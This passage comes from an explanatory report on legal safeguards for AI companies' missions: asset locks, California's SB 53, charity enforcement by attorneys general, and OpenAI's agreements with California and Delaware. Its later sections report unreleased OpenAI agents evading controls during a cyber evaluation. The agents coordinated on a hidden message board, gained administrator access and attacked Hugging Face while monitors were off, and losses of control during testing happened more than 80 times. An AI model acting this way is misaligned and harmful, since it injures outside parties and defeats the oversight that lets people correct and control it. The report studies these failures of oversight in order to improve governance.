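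The directors and members cannot vote these rules away, because they come from the statute and its regulations. A CIC can become a charity, whose assets are also locked, but it cannot become an ordinary company and keep the assets. It needs approval from the Regulator of Community Interest Companies to change its stated objects. The Regulator can also investigate a company, remove directors and bring proceedings in the company's name.

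City Health Care Partnership in Hull adopted this form in 2010, when it took over community health services from the National Health Service. Its staff can be shareholders. If a later board tried to sell its clinics cheaply to a private firm that some of the directors owned, the sale would break the asset lock even if every shareholder agreed. The Regulator could step in without waiting for a shareholder to complain.

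An asset lock is very good at keeping property within a public purpose but does much less to control how that property is used. A CIC must carry on activities that a reasonable person might consider beneficial to the community, and a laboratory building risky models in the name of medical progress could plausibly pass that test. The dividend cap would also make it very hard to raise the sums that frontier AI needs. The feature worth copying is that the lock is set by statute, so a board that wants to escape it has to persuade Parliament, which is much harder than persuading its own shareholders.

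### California's SB 53 and the incentive to promise less

California has applied a version of this idea to safety policies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

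Before this law, a board could ignore its safety policy without legal consequences unless the policy had misled somebody. Now it has to follow the policy or change it openly. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives nobody a veto over the text, so a new board can weaken the policy as long as it does so publicly.

Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of the framework. Employees who report dangers can sue if their employer retaliates against them, but they cannot enforce the framework itself. Not for Private Gain noted that some critics claimed OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Those critics could only ask the state to act.

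The penalty is also small. thezvi put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. Companies may fear the publicity and the investigation more than the fine.

The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects but leaves most of the substance to the company. If two companies have identical practices, the one with the stricter framework has more ways to break the law, so even a small penalty gives lawyers a reason to promise less. A legislature that wants to reward careful developers can end up exposing them to more liability than careless ones.

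OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the compliance document described earlier, may reflect this incentive. Its language on outside testing is weaker, and Not for Private Gain found that it also leaves out two commitments in the older Preparedness Framework. One is to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. The other makes the internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

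*Not for Private Gain* called the newer framework "watered-down". The framework's limited coverage of internal models matters most, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. If the framework mostly deals with released models, OpenAI's worst known failure of the year happened in the part of its work that its enforceable promises covered least. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, so the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI's framework covers that risk adequately.

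In OpenAI's favour, the newer document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which stayed in force. The company could reasonably argue that a single document would have been worse. If every sentence of the Preparedness Framework could have brought a penalty, the company's lawyers would probably have cut it down to the legal minimum, and its engineers would have lost the more demanding standard. A strict internal policy alongside a modest public one may produce better conduct than the modest one alone.

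That argument works while the people in charge want to follow the strict policy. A board that doesn't want to can compare the two documents to see exactly which commitments it can drop without a penalty. A company that wants to bind its successors can prevent this by publishing its strictest policy as its framework under SB 53. A later board could still amend the framework, but it would have to explain publicly which safeguard it was removing and why. Until it did so, the state could enforce every line. Few companies will do this while their rivals do not. The legislature could remove much of the disadvantage by setting minimum safeguards for everyone, or by reducing penalties for a company that goes beyond them and reports its own breaches promptly.

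| Device | Who holds the veto | Who can remove it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by electing and removing most directors | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Anthropic, and stockholders with large, long-held stakes |
| OpenAI's Class N stock | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The same board, by giving up the stock | The Foundation, as a shareholder; state attorneys general |
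| Ben & Jerry's independent board | The independent directors, on social mission and brand | In practice the parent company, through rules on who may serve | The independent board |
| Veto share, as at Ecosia | The Purpose Foundation, on sales and ownership rules | Nobody without the foundation's consent | The foundation, as a shareholder |
| UK asset lock | The Regulator of Community Interest Companies, applying the statute | Parliament | The Regulator, in the company's name |
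| Safety framework under SB 53 | Nobody; the company can amend it if it publishes its reasons | The company can amend its framework; only legislators can repeal the duty to have one | California's attorney general |

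## What an attorney general can do, and has done

If directors abandon a charity's mission and nobody with a vote or a veto stops them, the state attorney general can still sue them on behalf of the people the charity exists to help.

### Why the state speaks for a charity's beneficiaries

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous, or too hard to identify, to sue for themselves. If trustees steal from a scholarship fund, no pupil can prove that she would have won one of the scholarships. English courts began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the attorney general gradually became the main guardian of charitable property (Carlson and Calder, *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, 2018). In 1844 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could enforce charitable trusts even without a statute. Most states made their attorneys general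 responsible for enforcing them.

The arrangement also makes up for the lack of owners. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a nonprofit's directors have no financial stake in it and so no financial reason to supervise it closely. Donors often cannot check how a charity spent their money. The paper is by charity regulators defending their own work, but OpenAI's donors and beneficiaries have been in much the same position.

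This supervision covers charitable purposes and the property people have given for them. An ordinary company has neither, and its shareholders can sue or sell if they dislike what the board does. A PBC is much the same, since only its shareholders can enforce its balancing duty. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers* lists only two kinds of for-profit company under the office's oversight: professional fundraisers, and companies that accept property to be used for charity.

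The OpenAI Foundation therefore answers to the attorneys general as a charity. OpenAI Group answers to them mainly because the Foundation controls it and owns a large part of it. An attorney general could sue Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, for deceiving customers or breaking SB 53, but probably not for putting profit ahead of its mission. When xAI gave up its benefit status, no charity regulator had a reason to review the decision.

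An attorney general's power is limited even over a charity. Carlson and Calder quote a description of it as a duty to oversee the people in charge and bring abuses to a court, without any right to direct "the day-to-day affairs of the charity". For example, an attorney general can ask a judge to stop a charity from giving away its laboratory, but cannot decide what the laboratory should study.

### From an annual form to a lawsuit

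California's main statute on the subject is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. It covers charities from other states, such as the OpenAI Foundation, that do business or hold charitable property in California. A charity must register within 30 days of first receiving charitable property, submit its governing documents and report every year. On the annual form, it must disclose, among other things, any embezzlement and any contracts between the charity and its directors. The filings are public, so anyone can read OpenAI's original certificate and bylaws.

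The California Attorney General's charity registry is better at catching missing paperwork than a change of purpose. It listed 109,287 charities in 2024. Over the previous two years, its staff processed 139,071 annual renewals and sent 78,175 notices about late or incomplete filings. A board that files complete paperwork on time can reinterpret its mission every year without receiving such a notice.

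States also require advance notice of some large transactions, but seldom of a change to the mission. For *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016) surveyed state charity regulators in 2013 and 2014. Of the 44 attorneys general's offices whose notice rules they examined, 43% had to be told about mergers and only 14% about amendments to a charity's articles. A drafter can fill this gap by requiring the board, in the certificate, to notify the attorney general, say 60 days before it votes on any change to the purpose.

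Investigations often start with a news story, or with a complaint from a donor, employee or former director. California's Act lets the attorney general demand documents and sworn testimony before filing a lawsuit, while a private plaintiff usually has to file and survive a motion to dismiss before getting either. Delaware has similar powers and served a subpoena on OpenAI in 2026.

Many cases end in negotiation. In the survey, 88% of offices reported using settlements, 85% informal resolutions, and 79% formal litigation such as injunctions. These figures show which methods the offices use, but not how often. Lott and colleagues suggest that one reason to resolve cases informally is that a public accusation can drive donors away from the charity the office is trying to protect.

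If the state sues, California Government Code section 12598 entitles it to recover its legal fees and expert costs. The judge divides the bill between the charity and the individual defendants. This makes an expensive case easier for the state to afford, but a charity may end up paying both sides' lawyers with money people gave for its mission.

### Which remedies could restore a mission

| Remedy | What it does | Could it restore a mission? |
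|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stops a planned act or orders directors to take one | Yes, if the state acts in time |
| Removal of directors | Takes directors who broke their duties off the board | Yes, if someone independent chooses their successors |
| Repayment | Makes the people responsible return money to the charity | It restores the money but may not change the charity's conduct |
| Redirection of assets | Moves assets to a purpose close to the original one | It can save part of the purpose, often in another organisation |
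| Dissolution | Closes the corporation and passes its assets to other charities | Only if the new holder pursues the same mission |
| Fines and loss of registration | Punishes the charity or the people running it | No, except as a threat |

An injunction is usually the most useful remedy, because stopping a sale is much easier than reversing one. Removing directors can help less than it seems. If a court removed five of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors and did nothing else, the other six would elect the replacements, so the state would need to ask the court to appoint the new directors, or at least approve them.

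Repayment works well against theft, but a board can abandon a mission without taking any money. Fines are also small for an AI company. Section 12591.1 of the California Government Code sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 for violating the Act with intent to deceive or defraud.

Lawyers call the redirection of assets "cy pres", from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Courts traditionally allow it when the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable. For example, a hospital for a disease that no longer exists could use its money to treat a similar one. A board's loss of interest in its mission does not meet this test, so the state should ask the court to make the directors follow the original purpose or to replace them.

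Dissolving the OpenAI Foundation could put new people in control of OpenAI. The Foundation's assets would go to another charity, and if the Class N stock could go with them, that charity would appoint OpenAI Group's directors. But if the stock's special rights ended on transfer, dissolution would destroy the protection it was meant to preserve. A judge would be very reluctant to take that risk with a company of OpenAI's size.

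### Two states and one nonprofit

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law normally governs its directors' duties. Delaware's attorney general has a common-law power to represent a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Code adds powers over corporations in general, including one to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the certificate of incorporation of a company that abuses its privileges. Delaware has no charity register like California's, so its attorney general relies more on news reports and complaints.

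California's authority comes from the Foundation's presence there. The state can supervise charitable property in California, demand reports and sue in its own courts, but it cannot revoke a Delaware certificate of incorporation.

No statute determines which attorney general prevails if the two disagree. In its May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI declined to argue about the reach of the office's authority or the choice between the two states' laws, saying these questions were "not profitably addressed" while it was cooperating with both offices. This avoided a dispute with either state and left OpenAI able to raise its arguments later.

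Supervision by two attorneys general gives a mission some extra protection, because a board that persuades one still has to deal with the other. The risks are that they give conflicting orders or that each leaves the work to the other. In OpenAI's case, the two attorneys general coordinated their reviews.

### The Hershey Trust's abandoned sale

In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife set up a trust to run a school for orphans in Hershey, Pennsylvania. He later gave it control of his company. By 2002 the trust held 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and the company's shares made up over 58% of its investments. The trustees wanted to spread the risk, and in July news broke that they were seeking a buyer for the whole company. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion.

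The sale would have made the trust richer, and the deed gave the trustees wide discretion over investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, nonetheless asked a court on 12 August to rule that any sale needed the court's approval. He argued that a sale would harm the public, particularly the company's workers and the town. On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan barred the trustees from committing to any sale until he decided the case.

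Judge Morgan's opinion, attached to the appeal ruling in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), shows how little the state had to prove at this stage. Fisher could not say for certain that a buyer would close plants, but Morgan accepted that job losses were likely and that nobody could undo a completed sale. Morgan also doubted that the trust needed the money. In 1999 its officers had told the court that its accumulated income was more than enough to run the school.

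The trustees rejected every bid on 17 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hershey Trust Decides to Kiss Off All Bids*. The state had stopped a multibillion-dollar sale in five weeks without winning a final judgment. The appeal court upheld the injunction on 18 September. The trust had argued that an attorney general cannot block a lawful sale in the name of the public. Colins called this issue important but did not decide it.

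Pellegrini, an appeal judge, argued in his dissent in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* that the attorney general is not a trustee and may act only to enforce the founder's wishes or correct an abuse. Otherwise, he warned, the attorney general could intervene in every decision of every charity in the state. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* went further and called the way the attorney general and the courts had handled the case "outrageous".

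They have a point, because the trust existed to help children and Fisher was mainly protecting the charity's neighbours. He was also running for governor at the time. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated the cost of blocking the sale by separating the effect of the news on Hershey's share price from ordinary market movements. The shares rose by more than 25% on news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. The estimated loss was about $850 million for the trust and about $2.7 billion for all shareholders together.

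Those figures come from one company and measure money, not how well the trust served its mission. The trust already had more income than its school could spend, so another $850 million would not necessarily have let it teach more children. Morgan himself also raised a better argument for keeping the company. Hershey had designed the school, the town and the business to support one another, so selling control might have gone against his intentions, though no court decided whether it did.

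Morgan later dismissed his injunction because there was no longer a sale to stop, but he ordered the trust to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" of any plan to sell control, PLANSPONSOR reported. Fortune (2016) reported that the trust still owned close to a third of the company, and that this stake made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments. The trustees had been right about the concentration of risk, which had since grown worse.

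The attorney general also investigated the same trust after former pupils complained that its managers were drifting from its purpose, and the managers signed a separate reform agreement to avoid a lawsuit. After the failed sale, the trust changed its management, and the trust and the attorney general then loosened the agreement. The alumni association sued to restore it, but the trial court dismissed the case because the association had no standing, according to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later agreed, so the former pupils whose complaints had started the investigation could not stop the state from giving up part of the agreement.

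### The Cooper Union settlement

Cooper Union, a New York college of art, architecture and engineering, gave its undergraduates free tuition for more than a century. It then borrowed $175 million, largely for a new building, and ran short of money. In 2013 its board decided to charge new students up to about $20,000 a year from the autumn of 2014.

Students, teachers and alumni of Cooper Union sued in 2014, arguing that its founder, Peter Cooper, had required the college to be free. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, opened his own investigation. The college's president and five trustees resigned in June 2015, and Schneiderman announced a settlement that September.

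The settlement left tuition in place, but the college agreed to set up a committee to plan a return to free education, to accept an independent financial monitor, and to give alumni and students seats on the board. These terms were part of a court order, so a later board could not simply drop them. In 2018 the board adopted a plan to restore free tuition for all undergraduates within about ten years. In 2024 it announced that, for the next four years, final-year students would pay no tuition.

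This is probably the best example of a state helping to restore a mission. Schneiderman used the settlement to change who sat on the board and what information it received, and he gave it time to find the money without trying to run the college himself. It also helped that the promise was clear, since anyone can tell whether a college charges tuition. By contrast, no monitor could report each year on whether AGI was on course to benefit humanity.

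The state also had help from a private lawsuit, which came first, and from campaigners who kept the dispute in the news. Even so, several classes of students paid tuition that earlier classes had not, and no court ruled on whether Cooper had required the college to be free.

### California's health insurers

In the 1990s several nonprofit health plans in California became for-profit businesses. The largest was Blue Cross of California. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. The parent stayed nonprofit and at first argued that it had not converted and therefore did not have to give its assets to charity.

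Consumer groups objected, and the state eventually insisted on full value for the public. In 1996 the assets went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which together received more than $3 billion. Both still make grants for health care. The state's Department of Corporations, which licensed health plans at the time, led the negotiations, so the result is weaker evidence of the attorney general's power than people sometimes assume.

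The settlement was very successful at keeping charitable money in charity, but it did not keep the insurer nonprofit. WellPoint later became part of one of the country's largest for-profit health insurers, and the foundations have no control over how it treats patients. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would similarly have left a rich charity with no control over the business. Compensating a charity for giving up control does not preserve a mission about how the company behaves.

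In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits and labour groups asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, as Engadget reported in *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. The petition cited the health conversions as a precedent. OpenAI replied that it was not converting its nonprofit, and that the earlier actions had relied on a special statute for health facilities. The second point has some force even for insurers, which are not hospitals, because regulators also had specific powers over health plans. A company that needs a licence has a strong reason to settle, and no comparable licence exists for AI companies.

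### How few people do this work

Lott and colleagues counted about 355 lawyers and other staff overseeing charities in 48 states and other jurisdictions, an average of roughly seven each. But of the 41 attorney general offices that gave figures, 16 had less than one full-time post for this work, and only seven had ten or more. The person responsible for charities often handled consumer complaints as well.

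The numbers are more than a decade old, but regulators do not report much improvement. In 2025 Atkins and colleagues wrote that resources for oversight "largely remain static", even though the federal tax authorities had approved more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023.

Offices this small have to choose their cases. Of the 39 offices that gave interviews for the 2016 survey, 62% named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement and 36% named governance. A fake cancer charity has obvious victims and usually leaves bank records, whereas a dispute over whether a board has misread its mission can take years and end in a ruling that the directors had discretion.

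### How far to rely on an attorney general

OpenAI is too prominent to be overlooked, so understaffing matters less in its case than for a small charity. There can also be money for outside help in a large case. For its review of OpenAI, the Delaware Department of Justice hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. Bankers can judge whether a charity is getting a fair price for its shares, but to judge whether a model is safe to release, the state would need AI specialists who don't depend on the company. Many of the best-informed people have worked for a leading laboratory.

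Politics is harder to fix, because voters choose the attorney general in most states, including California and Delaware. Klick and Sitkoff argue that elected officials neglect charities because supervising them usually brings little political reward, and that when officials do intervene, they may be serving their own interests. If the company is famous, neglect is less likely, but self-interested intervention is more likely. Very few of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit can vote in either state. An attorney general may care more about local jobs and tax revenue, as Fisher apparently did, and could accept a weak promise on safety in return for a strong one on investment. A newly elected attorney general can also revive a case that the last one let drop.

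Settlements are quicker and cheaper than trials, and they can include terms that no judge would have ordered, such as Cooper Union's student trustees. But they leave the law unclear, and if a settlement is only a contract, the two sides that signed it can loosen its terms. A state that wants its terms to last should have a court adopt them as an order and name someone else who can ask the court to enforce them; in the Hershey case, the alumni would have been an obvious choice.

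Judges also give charity directors the benefit of the doubt when the state sues. Delaware's attorney general lost the Kirby foundation case even though the directors had an obvious conflict of interest. California's attorney general won the Queen of Angels case because the board had stopped running its hospital. A state has a much better chance against directors who have given up a specific activity than against directors who have reinterpreted a broad goal.

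Despite these weaknesses, an attorney general can do things that nobody else can. The office can sue without holding 2% of the shares or a seat on the board, and it can see internal documents before deciding whether to sue. In California, it has ten years to bring a charitable trust case. It also decides who else may sue in the state's name. By April 2025 California had refused to let Elon Musk do so, and he had to rely on his own standing, which was disputed.

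The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop a sale or restructuring. Hershey's trustees dropped their sale before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful, and OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control after talks with two attorneys general, neither of whom had sued. Buyers and investors do not want to complete a deal that a court may later undo, so a state can get much of what it wants just by withholding a statement that it does not object.

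An attorney general has this leverage only when there is a deal to hold up. A board needs no clearance from the state to gradually put less money into safety research or to read its mission a little more loosely each year. A charter's drafter can create other occasions for the state to step in by requiring the board to report to the attorney general every year on specific commitments, and to get a court's approval before dropping any of them.

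## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, and their first year

In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and both used this to obtain written promises about how it would govern itself afterwards. California's are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection that the state announced the next day. Not for Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two documents. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Just over a year later Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had put growth ahead of safety.

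### What California can enforce

The memorandum's only parties are the California Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, although many of the promises concern what the company, OpenAI Group, will do. If the company failed to publish its yearly report, for example, California's contract claim would be against the Foundation, which would then have to make the company comply. The Foundation can do this because it appoints the company's directors. This keeps the charity responsible for the business, but the state may end up suing a charity over something its subsidiary did.

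| Paragraph | What California gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A public report from OpenAI Group at least once a year | It has to show progress toward the mission, but not failures |
| 18 | Meetings with the company every quarter and with a Foundation committee twice a year, plus "timely information" | No stated right to particular documents |
| 19 | 21 days' notice of four kinds of change | No veto |
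| 20 | Experts at the Foundation's expense | Only for reviewing transactions that require the 21 days' notice |
| 24 | A San Francisco court for disputes | The state has to sue and win |
| 27 | OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone | A future attorney general could agree to end it |
| 28 | The state keeps all its other rights | It gains no new ones |

The memorandum requires OpenAI to give Bonta three weeks' notice of four changes: a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the mission in its certificate, an amendment that materially weakens the Class N stock, and a move of either headquarters out of California. It does not require notice before OpenAI restarts a test from which its models have escaped.

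If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock as part of a stock market listing, that would very likely count as a change of control. The Foundation would have to send Bonta a notice with all the material facts at least 21 days before consenting. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so if it left out what the Foundation was getting in return, Bonta could argue that the 21 days had not begun. He could hire bankers at the Foundation's expense. If he still disliked the deal, he could only try to talk the Foundation out of it or ask a judge to stop it. In the Hershey case, the court took 23 days to block the sale after the attorney general asked it to. Three weeks is therefore very little time unless the state starts preparing its case on the day the notice arrives.

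The memorandum sets no fines and provides for no monitor, and unlike the Cooper Union settlement, it is not part of a court order. If OpenAI breaks it, California would have to prove the breach and persuade a judge to order compliance. Paragraph 23 limits the terms to the two parties, so OpenAI's critics are unlikely to be able to enforce them.

Paragraph 28, which preserves all of Bonta's other rights, may prove more valuable than most of the promises. He can use any other state law against OpenAI without first showing that the company broke the memorandum.

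### Delaware's conditions

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings made her Statement of No Objection conditional on a list of commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, her office will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The phrase is vaguer than California's list of four changes but could cover more. It might include a new chair for the Safety and Security Committee or a higher threshold for dismissing the chief executive, neither of which is on California's list.

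Jennings could also sue the Foundation's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery if they approved something that betrayed the mission, even if they had not broken a commitment to her.

In either state, some breaches would be easy to prove. A judge can see whether OpenAI Group has published a report, or whether the Foundation has a second director who stays off the company's board, and can order OpenAI to comply. The state would find it much harder to show that directors had considered profit in a decision about safety, because it would need their emails or a director willing to talk.

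Either attorney general might also argue that OpenAI obtained its clearance with false or incomplete information. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed all material facts. But the restructuring closed in October 2025 and investors have relied on it since, so a judge would be far more likely to order new safeguards than to undo the restructuring.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

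The promises that most directly affect everyday safety decisions concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under paragraph 9 of California's memorandum, the committee stays at the Foundation and oversees the "safety and security processes and practices" by which OpenAI develops and deploys models. OpenAI Group must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require "mitigation measures", including halting a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

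These are broad powers. The memorandum names only one measure, halting a release, but the committee's job also covers development. It could probably require the company to test a dangerous model on computers without internet access, or suspend a test until the monitoring works.

The committee can only stop what it hears about, though. Paragraph 10 entitles its chair, Zico Kolter, to attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and to receive the same safety and security information as the board. If managers do not tell the board that a test has gone wrong, the paragraph does not require them to tell Kolter. A stronger clause would require staff to report certain events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, directly to the committee within a day.

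The committee's members are part-time directors, so they also need help. Under paragraph 13, OpenAI Group has to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources that it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right is unusually strong, but it helps only if the Foundation uses it. The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the text doesn't go that far.

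In September 2026 Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it had not yet appointed a chief executive. If the committee was short of staff, the Foundation's directors could have fixed this themselves, because most of them were also directors of the company, which would have supplied the staff.

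The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. He also said its requests for more data before its final review had ended up delaying a model many other times.

This is hard to interpret, because a company that accepts a delay without argument may respect its overseers or may lose little by waiting. Not for Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that it lacked details of when and why the committee had used its powers. A final review also comes late in a model's development, when the company may already have been running the model internally for months.

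### The attack on Hugging Face

The committee's hardest test so far was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI had not released. They were running as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, in a cybersecurity evaluation. For judging OpenAI's oversight, the important question is how many chances people had to stop them. Not for Private Gain assembled most of this timeline from OpenAI's own disclosures and other public reports:

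| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin exchanging messages on an improvised board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents take part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face |
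| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board as early as May but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Not for Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in these events, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. If the committee's members knew that agents had already got out and let the evaluations resume, they failed to use their powers. If nobody told them, the reporting failed and they could not have used those powers. The second explanation seems more likely for the attack itself, because by OpenAI's account the company did not know about it until Hugging Face raised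 the alarm. It is weaker for the events of 27 June and 4 July, which people inside OpenAI knew about at the time.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company saw it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening its controls on agents and spending significantly more on stopping such behaviour quickly. According to *Not for Private Gain*, the details OpenAI had released strongly suggested that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable.

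Both accounts can be true. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people did decide to restart the evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI's leaders have also argued that releasing AI broadly makes the world safer, because more people can then help society adapt to it. Directors could rely on that argument under the clause that lets them consider only the mission on safety questions. But the argument is about released models, so it does not explain why OpenAI let unreleased ones run without adequate monitoring.

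Not for Private Gain also asked whether OpenAI Group had considered only the mission when it made these decisions. The public record does not show that the company broke the rule. Employees may have restarted the evaluations to protect a release schedule, or because they believed the patch had worked. The clause forbids directors to give the release schedule any weight, but they may not have known there was a decision to make.

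Directors might be liable under Delaware law even if they did not know about a problem. They have to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and to respond to its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI has a committee for overseeing model safety, which puts its directors in a better position than Blue Bell's. A claim against them would be stronger if evidence showed that reports of escaping models never reached the committee, or that the committee received them and did nothing. Even then, the claimant would have to prove bad faith, not just poor oversight.

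The memorandum also leaves OpenAI free to reorganise its safety staff, and does not require it to notify the committee or the state before closing a safety team. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the company dissolved its Preparedness team right before the attack, the last of four safety teams to close. It places all four closures after the restructuring, but the same page spreads them over roughly two years, so some probably came earlier.

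### The subpoenas

California announced a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026, and news of a subpoena followed on 1 October. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta said AI developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. He did not mention the memorandum or OpenAI's charitable purpose.

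OpenAI's spokesman told reporters the company looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the attack, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The memorandum already entitled the state to regular meetings and timely information. But a subpoena covers specific questions and documents, and the state can ask a court to enforce it, so Bonta had good reason to use one even if the meetings were going well.

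Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that by then Iowa's attorney general was also leading a group of 15 states that wanted information from OpenAI about the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer law, was investigating several AI companies.

Baker reported Delaware's subpoena on 2 November. Jennings could use what she learns from it in a case about whether the Foundation's directors did their duty, though the subpoena does not commit her to bringing one. Iowa's attorney general does not have that option.

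### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under each law.

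The state treats the attack as one of a series of incidents. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report relaying NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK cautioned that the figure of more than 80 comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one set of incidents, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems.

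Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and would not give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

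If the state is right, its allegation also raises doubts about whether the committee could get the details. California had a subpoena, an agreement that promised it timely information, and the power to sue, and it says it still could not get the details. The committee's directors are part-time and have no known staff, although unlike the state, they have colleagues inside the company.

The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, and it also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million users who had read a misleading statement about safety. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of a charity's assets, which is awkward for the official who supervises charities.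 The Foundation could afford to pay, since Not for Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group at close to $200 billion.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the money. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the court could also order it to supervise the company more closely. Bonta would then have a court order on a subject the memorandum left largely to the Foundation's discretion.

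### Why California did not sue over the mission

Neither law in the caption is specifically about charities, and the complaint's introduction does not mention the memorandum. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not listed among the complaint's lawyers, but that may just mean another team is handling the case. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta explained the case by comparing AI models to cars and toys, and said the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

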